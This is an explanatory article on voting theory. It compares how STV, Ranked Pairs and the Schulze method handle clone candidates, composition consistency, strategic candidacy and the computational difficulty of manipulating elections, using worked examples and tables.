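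Tideman's random ballot would give candidate a a 3/5 chance of winning, since three of the five voters prefer a to b. Schulze objects to such odds on grounds of symmetry. Reversing every voter's ranking produces the same election with b and c swapped, so a's chance of winning should stay the same. If that chance were above one half, a would sometimes be the best candidate on both the original and the reversed ballots.

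Schulze also extends independence of clones to probabilities. When clones replace a candidate, their chances of winning must add up to that candidate's original chance, and each outsider's chance must stay the same. He makes an exception for candidates whom every voter ranks equally. If a and d are the only tied winners and no voter distinguishes between them, each has a chance of one half. If three equally ranked clones replace d, all four candidates must have the same chance, so a's falls to one quarter. Under Tideman's definition, the three replacements would not count as clones.

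Two candidates can also tie even when no margins are equal, if the strongest paths between them have the same weakest link. Schulze then excludes that link and compares the strongest remaining paths, repeating if necessary. Such a tie can affect only the order of the losers. Suppose x and y were both winners and the shared link went from u to v. The part of y's path from v to x would be stronger than this link. Since x is a winner, x would have a path to v that is at least as strong, and could continue from there to y without using the link. This would give x a path to y stronger than the link, so the link could not be the weakest on x's strongest path to y.

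Resolving every tie in the full ranking takes much longer than finding the set of winners. The time needed to compare paths can grow with the sixth power of the number of candidates instead of the third, so doubling the number of candidates can multiply that time by 64.

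## Which of the clones wins?

Independence of clones covers whether a clone wins, but not which clone. In the twelve-voter election, STV elects a1, although nine voters prefer a2 to a1. Ranked Pairs and the Schulze method elect a2.

STV elects a1 because it compares the clones using only the five ballots that rank one of them first. Those ballots favour a1 by 3 to 2 in the first round. The other seven voters all prefer a2 to a1, but they rank b or c first, and STV eliminates a2 before it counts their lower preferences. Ranked Pairs and the Schulze method use all twelve ballots to compare a1 with a2.

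STV can elect the clone that a much larger majority ranks below the other. Suppose 100 voters rank two clones, a1 and a2, and ten outsiders. Each outsider is ranked first by nine voters, and all ninety of those voters rank a2 second and a1 third. Of the other ten voters, six rank a1 first and a2 second, and four rank a2 first and a1 second. STV eliminates a2, who has the fewest first places, and a2's four ballots pass to a1, who then has ten. The outsiders have nine each, so STV eliminates them one after another, and their ballots pass to a1. Candidate a1 wins, although 94 of the 100 voters prefer a2 to a1.

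Under STV, which voters choose between the clones depends on when the other candidates are eliminated. In the twelve-voter election, the five voters who put the clones on top preferred a1 by 3 to 2, so a1 would have won a party primary limited to those voters. But if STV had eliminated c before a2, c's three ballots would have passed to a2, who would then have led a1 by 5 to 3. One could defend STV by comparing it to such a primary, but the comparison doesn't always hold.

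### Choosing a group, then a clone

A stronger criterion, composition consistency, also determines which clone wins. Berker and colleagues trace it to a 1996 paper by Laffond, Lainé and Laslier, who seem not to have known of Tideman's work. The criterion compares a rule's ordinary result with that of a two-stage election:

1. Divide the candidates into groups, each of which is either a clone set or a single candidate.
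2. Treat each group as one candidate and apply the rule to the groups. Every ballot gives a clear ranking of the groups, because no voter ranks an outsider between two clones.
3. Take each winning group, strike everyone else off the ballots, and apply the same rule to its members.

A rule f is composition-consistent if the two-stage election always has the same winners as the ordinary one, however we divide the candidates into groups. For a profile P and a division G, let P/G be the profile of rankings of the groups, and let P|K be P with only the members of group K left. Then f(P) must equal the union of f(P|K) over all groups K in f(P/G). The definition applies only to neutral rules, which treat all candidates equally.

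In the twelve-voter election, merging a1 and a2 into a group A gives this profile:

- 5 voters: A b c
- 4 voters: b c A
- 3 voters: c A b

In the first stage, STV eliminates c, and A then beats b by 8 to 4. In the second stage, a2 beats a1 by 9 to 3. So a2 wins the two-stage election, but STV elects a1 when all four candidates stand separately, which means STV is not composition-consistent. Ranked Pairs and the Schulze method elect a2 either way.

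Every composition-consistent rule is independent of clones. Let a clone set K form one group and each outsider a group of its own. If a clone withdraws, K becomes a smaller group, but each voter ranks the groups as before. A neutral rule therefore selects the smaller group if and only if it selected K, and it selects the same outsiders. A group contains a final winner exactly when it wins the first stage, because the rule always picks somebody from a winning group. By composition consistency, the ordinary election has the same winners as the two-stage one, so both conditions for independence of clones hold. The converse is false, since STV is independent of clones but not composition-consistent.

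GOCHA, the rule that declares a tie when there is a cycle at the top, is another example. In the twelve-voter election all four candidates are in the cycle, so all four win. The two-stage version first declares a tie between A, b and c, and then picks a2 from A, so a1 should not be among the winners. According to Berker and colleagues, one version of the uncovered set rule does pass. It rejects a candidate x if some y beats x and everyone who beats y also beats x. Here it rejects a1, because a2 beats a1, and c, the only candidate who beats a2, also beats a1. It rejects nobody else, so a2, b and c tie. This rule produces a single winner only when there is a Condorcet winner.

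### Clones that tie because of outsiders

The Schulze method fails in a different way. Berker and colleagues show this with an election of 15 voters, in which b and c are clones:

- 6 voters: b c a d
- 5 voters: d c b a
- 2 voters: a d b c
- 2 voters: a d c b

The margins are:

| | b | c | a | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | – | 1 | 7 | −3 |
| c | −1 | – | 7 | −3 |
| a | −7 | −7 | – | 5 |
| d | 3 | 3 | −5 | – |

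In a two-stage election, the group of b and c beats a by 7 votes, a beats d by 5, and d beats the group by 3. The Schulze method chooses the group, and b then beats c by 8 votes to 7.

When all four candidates stand separately, however, b and c tie. Candidate b has a path to c through a and d, with victories of 7, 5 and 3. The path's strength is therefore 3, which is greater than b's direct victory by 1. Candidate c also has a path of strength 3 to b through the same two outsiders, so neither outranks the other. Both outrank a and d. Holliday and Pacuit's Split Cycle rule produces the same tie.

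A short calculation shows when this happens. Let s be the strength of the strongest route that leaves the clone set, passes through one or more outsiders, and comes back. All the clones have the same margins against each outsider, so this route can start at any clone and end at any other. Let T(x, y) be the strength of the strongest path from clone x to clone y that stays inside the set. Then

S(x, y) = max{T(x, y), s}.

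So x outranks y only if T(x, y) is larger than both T(y, x) and s. In the 15-voter election, b's victory over c has strength 1 and s is 3, so the victory has no effect. In the 12-voter election, a2 beats a1 by 6 and s is 2, so a2 outranks a1.

The formula also ensures that if a clone would win among the clones alone, no other clone outranks it in the full election. The Schulze method can therefore add clones to the set of winners, but unlike STV, it never replaces that clone with another.

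The extra winners still matter when somebody has to break the tie. Drawing a ballot at random, as Tideman suggests, would elect c with probability 7/15. A larger electorate wouldn't remove the tie. If a thousand voters cast each of the 15 ballots, b beats c by 1,000 votes, but each candidate still has a path of strength 3,000 to the other. The tie persists because b and c are clones, so d must beat both by the same margin.

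If one more voter ranks the candidates c d b a, d's margin over b rises to 3,001 and its margin over c falls to 2,999. The path from c to b is then stronger than the path from b to c, so c wins outright under the Schulze method, although b beats c by 999 votes. Candidates b and c are no longer strictly clones, since one voter in 15,001 ranks d between them. Ranked Pairs elects b with or without the extra ballot.

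STV does not fail on the 15-voter election. It eliminates c, who has no first places, and then a, whose four ballots go to d. Candidate d beats b by 9 to 6. With b and c merged, d beats the group by the same score. The three rules thus compare as follows:

| Rule | 12 voters, ordinary | 12 voters, two-stage | 15 voters, ordinary | 15 voters, two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STV | a1 | a2 | d | d |
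| Schulze | a2 | a2 | b and c | b |
| Ranked Pairs | a2 | a2 | b | b |

### How Ranked Pairs keeps outsiders out of the choice

In the 15-voter election, Ranked Pairs accepts the victories of b and c over a, and then a's victory over d. It skips d's victories over b and c, because b and c already rank above a, and a ranks above d. Finally, it accepts b's victory over c, which gives the ranking b c a d. The route through a and d doesn't affect the order of b and c, because Ranked Pairs skipped d's victories over them.

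Berker and colleagues prove that Ranked Pairs is composition-consistent if one fixed voter's ranking breaks all ties between margins. They adapt the idea of a stack, which Zavist and Tideman used to show that this version is independent of clones.

A fixed tie-breaking voter gives the list of victories a definite order, so the new proof uses a stricter kind of stack. If x ranks above y, a chain must run down the ranking from x to y in which every step comes earlier in the list than y over x. Only the ranking that Ranked Pairs produces meets this condition.

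This ranking keeps the clones together, so a chain that runs down it from one clone to another can pass only through other clones. The order of the clones therefore meets the same condition in an election among the clones alone, and Ranked Pairs would produce that order there too. If we merge the clones into one candidate, the remaining ranking also meets the condition. Both stages of the two-stage election therefore agree with the ordinary count.

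The other ways of breaking ties fail. Tideman's original version, which counts everyone who can win under some order of the tied victories, isn't even independent of clones. The version that lets every voter break the ties in turn, and pools the winners, is independent of clones but not composition-consistent. Berker and colleagues prove this with two ballots:

- Voter 1: a b c
- Voter 2: c b a

Every margin is zero, so the tie-breaking voter's ranking becomes the result. Candidate a wins when voter 1 breaks the ties and c wins when voter 2 does, so the pooled winners are a and c. If the clones a and b are merged into a group, the group ties with c, and both win in the first stage. In the second stage, voter 1 picks a from the group and voter 2 picks b, so the winners are a, b and c. No single tie-breaking voter would elect b, who wins only because voter 1 can break the tie between the group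 and c while voter 2 breaks the tie inside the group.

Adding b doesn't obviously improve the result, since neither voter ranks b first. In the 15-voter election, composition consistency rules out a clone if most voters prefer the other clone. In this two-voter election, it requires a tie among more candidates.

| Rule | Independent of clones | Composition-consistent |
|---|---|---|
| STV | Yes | No |
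| Schulze, before breaking ties | Yes | No |
| GOCHA | Yes | No |
| Ranked Pairs, every possible order | No | No |
| Ranked Pairs, one voter's ranking | Yes | Yes |
| Ranked Pairs, every voter's ranking in turn | Yes | No |

The successful version of Ranked Pairs gives one voter special power. Berker and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable for rules that output complete rankings, if composition consistency applies to the whole ranking. The same two ballots show why. If a rule treats both voters and all candidates equally, a tie between two candidates must allow both orders. Merging a and b then gives four possible rankings, a b c, b a c, c a b and c b a. Merging b and c instead gives a b c, a c b, b c a and c b a. The rule can't produce both lists. This problem doesn't arise if the number of voters is odd, or if the rule only has to name winners.

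### Does Schulze disagree?

Schulze lists composition consistency among his method's properties, citing his paper's section on tie-breaking, but Berker and colleagues list the method among those that fail it. The two claims concern different outputs. Berker and colleagues examine the set of winners before any tie-breaking. Schulze's section concerns the chances of winning, and of each possible ranking, after a tie-breaking procedure that may involve drawing voters at random.

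If one candidate beats two others by equal margins, one step of that procedure applies the Schulze method to those two alone and treats the victory over the loser as the stronger one. In the 15-voter election, d beats b and c by 3 each, and b beats c when only those two stand, so the step counts d's victory over c as stronger than d's victory over b. The path from b to c is then stronger than the path from c to b, and b wins without a random draw. Schulze also illustrates the step with a 19-voter election in which a and b aren't clones, because one voter ranks c between them. The step can still break their tie because d beats both by 3.

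He states the requirements for the order of the clones as part of independence of clones. The chance that the clones finish in a given order must be the same as if only the clones had stood. For the chance of winning, let r be the chance that the clone set wins, X the chance that clone x would win among the clones alone, and Y the chance that x wins the full election. Then

max{0, r + X − 1} ≤ Y ≤ min{r, X}.

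If the clone set is certain to win, r is 1 and Y must equal X, as in the two-stage election. If r and X are both one half, Y can be anything from zero to one half, whereas a two-stage election with a separate draw at each stage would require Y to be exactly one quarter. Schulze's outline of the proof derives these conditions directly from the step that orders equal victories.

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig give a stricter definition of composition consistency for probabilities, which multiplies the chances from the two stages. Berker and colleagues note that Ranked Pairs with a randomly chosen tie-breaking voter fails it on the two ballots above. Candidates a and c each win with probability one half, but the two-stage election with a and b merged gives a and b one quarter each and c one half.

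Schulze's tie-breaking must fail this definition on the same ballots. Since b and c are clones, his version of independence of clones gives a the same chance of winning as in a tie between two candidates, which is one half. Since a and b are also clones, c gets one half too, which leaves b with no chance. No rule that treats all voters equally and all candidates equally, and gives each candidate one definite chance, can satisfy the definition on these ballots, because merging a and b requires a's chance to be one quarter, while merging b and c requires it to be one half.

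The two papers therefore don't contradict each other. The basic Schulze method, as most descriptions define it, can declare a tie where composition consistency requires a single clone to win. The full procedure resolves that tie in favour of the clone who would win among the clones alone. It doesn't change the result of the election with 15,001 voters, where d's margins over b and c are no longer equal and c wins without a tie.

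### Working down a tree of clone sets

One could also make a rule composition-consistent by carrying out the two stages explicitly, but this is difficult because clone sets can overlap. Berker and colleagues give the example of two ballots, a b c d and d c a b. The clone sets include {a, b}, {c, d} and {a, b, c}, so it is unclear whether c should be grouped first with d or with a and b.

Their solution uses a tree that Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko adapted to clones in 2012. The top of the tree contains all the candidates, and each branch leads to a smaller group until only single candidates remain. At some points in the tree, no combination of branches forms a clone set except all of them together. At others, the branches have a fixed order that every voter either follows or reverses, so any neighbouring branches form a clone set. In the example, the top has three branches in a fixed order: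 the pair a and b, then c, then d. The pair then splits into a and b.

The transformed rule works down this tree:

1. Start at the top, and treat each branch as one candidate.
2. If the branches have no fixed order, apply the original rule to them and follow every winning branch.
3. If they do have a fixed order, apply the rule only to the first two. If the first wins, follow the first branch. If the second wins, follow the last branch. If they tie, follow all of them.
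4. Repeat inside each branch until only single candidates remain.

Two branches are enough in step 3 because every pair has the same result. If seven voters rank the branches in order and four rank them in reverse, each branch beats every later one by 7 to 4.

In the 12-voter election, the transformed version of STV first chooses the branch with a1 and a2, then chooses a2 from that branch. In the 15-voter election, the transformed Schulze method first chooses the branch with b and c, then chooses b.

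Berker and colleagues prove that this procedure makes any neutral rule composition-consistent. It changes nothing if the original rule is already composition-consistent or if there are no clones. It also preserves equal treatment of voters and the guarantee of a single winner. If the original rule always elects a Condorcet winner, the new one does too, because that candidate's branch beats every other branch and the candidate beats everyone else within it. An older repair by Laffond and colleagues extends a rule to the smallest composition-consistent rule that includes all its winners, but this can create new ties and lose the Condorcet property.

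The transformation is also fast. With n voters and m candidates, building the tree takes time proportional to at most nm³. The original rule then runs on the branches at one point in the tree at a time. If forty candidates form eight groups of five, with no other clone sets, it never compares more than eight candidates at once. This can make even the original version of Ranked Pairs manageable, although finding its winners is NP-complete in general.

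But the transformation can destroy monotonicity. It can also make the result depend on candidates outside the smallest group that beats everyone else, or make some voters worse off for having voted. This happens because a changed ballot or an extra candidate can alter the clone sets, and therefore the tree.

Minimax, which is monotonic, shows how this happens. Take Tideman's Example 4, in which w, x and y are clones and each beats z by 3, and double every group to make 54 voters. The transformed minimax first chooses the clones over z, by 30 votes to 24. It then elects w, whose worst defeat among the clones is the smallest, at 10. Now suppose one voter changes z w x y to w z x y, moving the winner up. This ballot separates w from the other clones, and no clone sets remain, so ordinary minimax applies to all four candidates. Although z loses to every other candidate, it now wins because its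 worst defeat is by only 8, while w's is still by 10.

One ballot is enough here because rules that search for clones first have "ragged edges", which is why Tideman rejected them. He represented each profile as a point in a space, with its position set by the share of voters who cast each possible ballot. Clones exist only where no ballot separates them, so every such point has others arbitrarily close to it where the rule follows a different procedure. He made the same objection to rules that look for a Condorcet winner first and use another method if there is none.

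The objection applies only to searching for clones. Ranked Pairs with a fixed tie-breaking voter satisfies composition consistency without this search, using the same counting steps whether or not there are clones.

Berker and colleagues define weaker versions of the lost properties, which apply only to changes that leave the clone sets intact, and the transformation preserves these versions. They argue that clones reflect where candidates stand in a space that all voters perceive, so a realistic change to the ballots wouldn't break up a clone set. This is hard to accept for large electorates, where a single unusual ballot can break one up.

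They concede that clone sets are unlikely in political elections, and without clone sets the transformation has no effect. They see more use for it when the candidates or voters aren't people. For instance, slightly altered versions of an AI model may finish next to one another on every benchmark, and search algorithms may rank copied web pages together. In such cases, adding another clone can cost almost nothing.

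## Can candidates still gain by running or withdrawing?

Candidates decide whether to run, and many care who wins if they lose. Economists study this choice as a game called strategic candidacy. Each candidate either runs or drops out, the voters' rankings stay fixed, and the voting rule picks a winner from those who run. A rule is candidate-stable if, when every candidate is running, none would prefer the result if they alone dropped out.

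A voting rule is candidate-stable if no candidate can gain by withdrawing. In 2001 the economists Bhaskar Dutta, Matthew Jackson and Michel Le Breton proved that dictatorship, where one voter's ballot decides everything, is the only candidate-stable rule that always elects a candidate whom every voter ranks first. As Berker and colleagues describe the result, it assumes that every candidate likes their own victory best but may rank the others in any order. STV, Ranked Pairs and the Schulze method all elect a unanimous first choice and are not dictatorships, so each sometimes rewards a candidate for withdrawing.

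In the twelve-voter election, b can gain by withdrawing. With all four candidates running, each of the three rules elects one of the clones a1 and a2. If b drops out, c has seven of the twelve first places and wins under all three. Every voter who ranks b first puts c second and the clones last, so if b has the same preferences, b gains by dropping out. Independence of clones does not prevent this, because b is not a clone of anyone.

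### When running is always safe

Berker and colleagues obtain a positive result by restricting candidates' preferences. They count the full field as a clone set and define the distance between two candidates as one less than the size of the smallest clone set containing both. In the twelve-voter election, a1 and a2 are at distance 1, and every other pair is at distance 3. Each candidate wants the winner to be as near as possible and considers it the worst outcome if nobody runs.

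They prove that if a rule is independent of clones and always picks a single winner, running is a dominant strategy, meaning that a candidate never does better by dropping out, whatever the others do. To see why, suppose that w would win if x dropped out, and let K be the smallest clone set that contains both x and w. The members of K who are running either form a clone set or make up the whole field. Either way, since a member of K wins without x, a member of K also wins if x runs. That winner is no farther from x than w is, because K contains both x and that winner.

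The argument fails under plurality. In the twelve-voter election, a2 gains by dropping out because the winner changes from b, at distance 3 from a2, to a1, at distance 1.

The theorem avoids the 2001 result because its assumptions rule out b's motive for withdrawing. The smallest clone set that contains b and anyone else is the full field, so b is equally far from a1, a2 and c, and the model treats b as indifferent among them. Most large elections probably have no clone sets. In such elections every candidate is equally far from every other, so the theorem covers only candidates who don't care who wins if they lose.

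The distances can also misrepresent what candidates want. Berker and colleagues point out that two extremists from opposite ends of politics may be clones merely because every voter ranks them last. In the model, each would then rather see the other win than any moderate. The model also leaves out the cost of running, although a party with a fixed campaign budget may have good reason to back only one candidate.

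One part of the result holds without any assumption about distance. Suppose x has exactly one clone, y, who is also running. If x withdraws, independence of clones guarantees that any outsider who was winning still wins. The only possible change is that y wins instead of x, so x should run, whatever x thinks of the other candidates.

### Rivals within a clone set

A candidate who cares only about winning personally should always run, since there is no other way to win. But such a candidate may want another clone to stay out. Under STV, a2 loses the twelve-voter election to a1 but would win if a1 withdrew. Under Ranked Pairs and the Schulze method, a1 loses to a2 but would win if a2 withdrew. A party that would be happy with either of them need not care, but the candidates have reason to press each other to stand down.

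With three clones, one of them can decide which of the other two wins. In Tideman's Example 4, where w, x and y are clones, w wins under STV, Ranked Pairs and the Schulze method. If x withdraws, y wins under all three. In the model, x is indifferent between w and y because both are at distance 2 from x. If x actually prefers y, x gains by withdrawing, and y has a reason to offer x something in return. Composition consistency, which also governs the choice among the clones, does not remove this incentive, since Ranked Pairs with a fixed tie-breaking voter satisfies it and still gives these two results.

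### Can candidates tell that running is safe?

Candidates may drop out even when running is safe. *Obvious Independence of Clones* describes a candidate who doubts the theory and drops out as a precaution, and another who understands it but drops out because supporters might blame them for a defeat.

The economist Shengwu Li studied a similar problem in 2017, using auctions as an example. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, your best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you, but to see this you have to work through what would happen under different bids by the others. In an ascending auction, where the price rises until one bidder remains, it is much easier to see that you should stay in until the price reaches your value, because quitting earlier gets you nothing and staying until then can't leave you with a loss.

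Li calls a strategy obviously dominant if the best possible result of departing from it is no better than the worst possible result of following it, judged from the moment of departure. An obviously strategy-proof procedure gives every participant such a strategy.

Running under STV can fail this test even when it is a dominant strategy. Berker and colleagues consider a1's choice in the twelve-voter election when all the candidates decide simultaneously whether to run. If a1 runs, the worst case is that b drops out and c wins, at distance 3. If a1 drops out, the best case is that everyone else runs and a2 wins, at distance 1. Dropping out looks better only because the two cases assume different decisions by b. If b drops out, c wins whether or not a1 runs. The same comparison wrongly makes dropping out look better for a1 under Ranked Pairs and the Schulze method.

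### Making the count itself obvious

*Obvious Independence of Clones* applies Li's idea to the count. A rule passes if officials can count it by eliminating one candidate at a time, in a way that meets four conditions:

1. At every stage, the list of eliminated candidates matches a stage of the count with only one clone. For this comparison, we strike all the clones off the list while one of them survives, and all but the last to go once none does.
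2. An observer reads the record of the count as it grows but can do only a few simple operations. This observer can never name with certainty a candidate who will lose but is not yet on the list.
3. Renaming the candidates changes only the names on the list, and reordering the ballots changes nothing.
4. The candidate left at the end is the rule's winner.

Without condition 2, officials could rank all the candidates in private and then announce the losers from the bottom up. The paper proves that every clone-independent rule would then pass.

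**STV passes.** In the twelve-voter election, the ordinary count eliminates a2, c and b in that order. If a2 does not run, it still eliminates c and then b. The order holds because votes transfer from one clone to another, which is also the key step in the proof that STV is independent of clones.

The observer cannot predict the next elimination because the lower choices on the ballots have not yet been read. But a candidate with more than half the votes is certain to win, so seeing such a majority would reveal all the losers. The paper's answer is that this observer cannot work out what half the votes would be. A person watching a real count could easily do so, so condition 2 is more a technical device than a description of what people would notice.

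**Ranked Pairs passes, if we ignore ties.** The winner has no accepted defeat, so a candidate is eliminated as soon as the rule accepts a victory over them. In the twelve-voter election, a2's victory over a1 eliminates a1, b's victory over c eliminates c, and the clones' victories over b eliminate b. With only one clone, c is eliminated first and then b. All the clones beat an outsider by the same margin, so the outsider is eliminated at the same point however many clones there are. If every clone loses, an outsider must eliminate the last one, since the clones could not all eliminate one another without completing a cycle.

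**The Schulze method fails.** Once a count has compared the strongest paths between two candidates, the observer knows that one of them has lost, so the procedure must eliminate that candidate at once. It can therefore bring only one new candidate at a time into the comparisons. It can't choose that candidate using the candidates' names (condition 3) or the final result (condition 2), so it must use the margins.

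The paper then constructs an election where the margins can't determine which of two pseudo-clones, g and h, leaves first. The two tie with each other, and every other candidate beats both by the same margin. Suppose we add a clone g' whom g beats, and h leaves before the last of g and g'. Condition 1 then requires h to leave before g in the original election. If we instead add a clone h' whom h beats by the same margin, the margins are the same with g and h swapped. So g leaves before the last of h and h', and condition 1 requires g to leave before h in the original election, a contradiction. If h leaves after the last of g and g', a contradiction follows in the same way.

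This proof depends on the tie between g and h. Swapping them leaves every margin unchanged, so no procedure based only on margins could choose which to eliminate first, even without an added clone. Ranked Pairs faces the same problem in this election, because each of the other candidates beats g and h by equal margins. The paper sets ties aside when it considers Ranked Pairs but relies on one to reject the Schulze method, so the proof does not establish a clear difference between the two. A Schulze count must still compute path strengths before it can eliminate anybody, which makes it harder to see during the count that clones have no effect.

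The paper also claims that if a clone quits during a count that meets the four conditions, officials need not restart the count. This is safe only while another clone is still in the count. Suppose a1 quits the twelve-voter election after the first round of STV. Candidate a2 is already out, so no clone remains, and b beats c by 9 to 3, whereas a2 would have won if a1 had never run.

### Asking candidates later

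Berker and colleagues change when candidates decide whether to run, which makes the decision obvious. Voters first rank everyone who might run. Officials then work down the tree of clone sets from the composition-consistent procedure, and wait until the count reaches a candidate's group to ask whether that candidate is running.

In the twelve-voter election, officials first ask b and c whether they will run, and then count the clones as one candidate, A, against whichever of them is running. If A wins, officials ask a1 and a2, who by then know that the clones have won. For a1, the worst result of running is that a2 wins, which is also the best result of dropping out, so running is obviously dominant.

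They prove that this holds for every candidate under any neutral rule that officials count in this way. If the rule is already composition-consistent, the winner is the same as in an ordinary count among the candidates who run. With STV or the Schulze method, the procedure may change which clone wins. The result still relies on the earlier assumption about distance, since b must be indifferent between c and the clones.

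The procedure also makes it easier to hold officials accountable. They can promise each candidate they ask that, if the candidate runs, the winner will come from the smallest clone set that contains them and at least one other candidate. The candidate can check this promise against the result without knowing how the rest of the count went.

According to a footnote by Berker and colleagues, the 2022 definition of obvious independence of clones is identical to composition consistency. But the two give different verdicts on STV:

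| Rule | Obviously independent of clones (2022) | Composition-consistent |
|---|---|---|
| STV | Yes | No |
| Ranked Pairs | Yes, ignoring ties | Yes, if one voter's ranking breaks ties |
| Schulze | No | No, before breaking ties |

The 2022 definition requires that clones not change the order in which the other candidates are eliminated, but it allows any clone to outlast the other clones. STV can therefore satisfy the definition without electing the clone that most voters prefer.

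### Why parties still hold primaries

Berker and colleagues observe that the major American parties still hold primaries to pick a single nominee for the few elections that use STV. A party whose candidates were clones could enter all of them without reducing its chance of winning, which would give voters more choice. They suggest that primaries may persist because independence of clones does not ensure that the best clone wins, or because candidates do not trust it to protect them.

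Neither explanation has direct evidence, and parties have other reasons for caution. Candidates from the same party are rarely exact clones, and some supporters may rank only one of them, which can split the vote even under STV. A party that understands STV may still want a primary to avoid this.

With a composition-consistent rule, a party could hold the contest among its own candidates after the main election. The main ballot would list parties instead of candidates, and only the winning party would need to choose among its members. The result would be the same as if all the candidates had stood together, if each party is a clone set and every voter takes part in the later contest. A primary restricted to the party's own supporters could choose a different candidate.

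### How easy is it to exploit clones under other rules?

A campaign that wants to exploit clones must work out whom to clone and how many times. Elkind and colleagues studied how hard this is when the campaign knows all the ballots. The campaign cannot control how voters order a candidate's clones, so a plan may work only if that order is favourable.

Under plurality, any candidate with at least one first place can benefit from the cloning of rivals. For example, a2 has two first places in the twelve-voter election. A campaign for a2 could replace each of the other three candidates with two clones. If those candidates' supporters divide as evenly as possible, nobody has more than two first places, and a2 ties for victory. No such plan is certain to succeed, because all the voters might order the clones the same way. But if they order the clones at random, the campaign can make success as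 likely as it wants, short of certainty, by adding enough clones.

Under the veto rule, a campaign can guarantee at least a tie by running enough clones. If ten voters rank its candidate last, it can replace that candidate with eleven clones, and at least one of them will receive no last-place votes.

Plurality with a runoff, which sends the two candidates with the most first places to a second round, can even elect a candidate who loses to everyone else head to head:

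- 8 voters: c a b d
- 3 voters: a b d c
- 3 voters: b a d c
- 3 voters: d a b c

Candidate c reaches the runoff but loses 9 to 8. If two clones replace c and divide c's eight first places equally, both reach the runoff and one of them wins. STV prevents this by eliminating one of the clones before the final round and transferring its votes.

Under the Borda count, a candidate can gain when someone else is cloned. Suppose three voters rank a c b d and one ranks d c b a. Candidate a beats c by 9 points to 8. If three clones replace b, c wins by 16 points to 15, however the voters order the clones. The fourth voter ranks all three clones between c and a, which increases c's lead over a on that ballot by two points, while a's lead over c on the other ballots stays the same.

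This table shows whom a plan could make at least a joint winner, if the voters order the clones favourably, and how hard it is to find such a plan at the lowest cost:

| Rule | Who could win | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Anyone with a first place | Easy |
| Veto | Anyone | Easy |
| Plurality with runoff | Anyone with two first places, and some with one | Easy |
| Minimax | Anyone whom no single rival beats on every ballot | Easy |
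| Borda | Anyone whom no single rival beats on every ballot | Easy if all clones cost the same, otherwise NP-hard |
| Copeland, odd number of voters | Anyone in the uncovered set | NP-hard |
| One point for each of the top k places, k ≥ 2 | No simple test known | NP-hard even if clones are free |

NP-hard problems are at least as hard as the NP-complete ones, such as finding all the winners under the original version of Ranked Pairs.

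A plan that is easy to compute may still be unlikely to work. Under minimax, it works only if the clones form lopsided cycles. Elkind and colleagues tested how often random rankings would produce the most extreme case, in which, for each clone, all but at most one voter prefer the same other clone. With five voters, this happened once in a million trials for 20 clones and three times for 50. With seven voters, it never happened. These trials support Tideman's guess that minimax's failures would be very rare, at least when voters order the clones at random.

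### Other ways to change the result

Cloning plans like these cannot replace one outsider with another under a clone-independent rule, but there are other ways to interfere. Somebody might add or remove candidates who are not clones, add or remove voters, bribe voters, or persuade them to misreport their rankings. Parkes and Xia, in *A Complexity-of-Strategic-Behavior Comparison between Schulze’s Rule and Ranked Pairs*, examined how hard it is to find a successful plan of each kind. Maushagen, Niclaus and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Completing the Picture of Control in Schulze and Ranked Pairs Elections*, brought the results up to date and repaired a faulty proof about deleting candidates under the Schulze method:

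| Action and aim | Ranked Pairs | Schulze |
|---|---|---|
| Add candidates to elect someone | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Add candidates to stop someone | NP-complete | Open in 2024 |
| Delete candidates to elect someone | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Delete candidates to stop someone | NP-complete | Easy |
| Add, delete or bribe voters, for either aim | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Misreport rankings, for either aim | NP-complete | Easy |

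The results for Ranked Pairs assume a fixed way of breaking ties. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (Chavrimootoo, Clingerman and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problems of electing one candidate and stopping another from winning never coincide under any voting rule. Some other forms of interference that look different do succeed in exactly the same elections.

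"Easy" in the last row means that a voter can quickly find out whether misreporting would work, not that it usually would. Parkes and Xia show that a single voter can make a candidate the sole Schulze winner only if that candidate already ties for first when everyone else's ballots are counted. The voter can then follow Schulze's instructions for filling in a ballot that breaks the tie.

Stopping a candidate is somewhat easier. One ballot can change each margin by at most 1, so m ballots can strengthen the paths in one direction by m and weaken those in the other by m. If x is the sole winner on the other ballots, m voters can prevent x from winning alone exactly when some candidate y satisfies

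S(y, x) ≥ S(x, y) − 2m.

In the twelve-voter election, the strongest path from a2 to b has strength 4 and the strongest path back has strength 2. Adding one voter with the ballot b c a2 a1 changes both strengths to 3, so a2 and b tie.

NP-hardness concerns only the worst case, so most elections may still be easy to manipulate. Parkes and Xia acknowledge this and cite earlier work showing that, with high probability, a coalition can tell from its size alone whether misreporting will succeed. They argue that a worst-case barrier is better than none.

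The barrier also depends on having many candidates. Maushagen and colleagues cite a proof that, for any fixed number of candidates, bribery, misreporting, and adding or deleting candidates or voters all become tractable under both rules. With ten candidates, someone who wants to elect one of them by removing others has only 512 possible fields to check, and a computer can count each one quickly. The twelve-voter election has only eight, including the field without b, where c wins.

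## What happens when candidates are only nearly clones?

A single ballot can break up a clone set, and independence of clones then no longer restricts the result. Approximate clones are candidates whom most voters, but not all, rank next to each other. Delemazure finds that clone-independent rules are not guaranteed to cope with approximate clones, but mostly do on real ballots.

### Measuring how close two candidates are

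Delemazure measures the distance between two candidates x and y in two ways:

- α is the share of voters who rank at least one outsider between x and y.
- β is the average number of outsiders between them. It is also the average number of swaps of neighbouring candidates needed to bring x and y together on every ballot.

β is the average of |rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(y)| − 1 over all voters, where rᵢ(x) is the place of x on voter i's ballot. Both measures are zero for exact clones. With three candidates they are always equal, because there is only one candidate besides x and y.

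With more candidates they can disagree, as they do in the twelve-voter election:

| Pair | Voters who separate them | Outsiders in between, over all ballots | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 and a2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b and c | 3 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| a1 and b | 7 | 11 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| a2 and b | 9 | 9 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Fewer voters separate b from a1 than from a2, but four of them put two candidates between b and a1. So a1 is closer to b by α, and a2 is closer by β. The two measures can differ far more than this. If one voter in ten ranks a pair first and last among a hundred candidates, and the other nine rank them next to each other, α is only 0.1 but β is 9.8.

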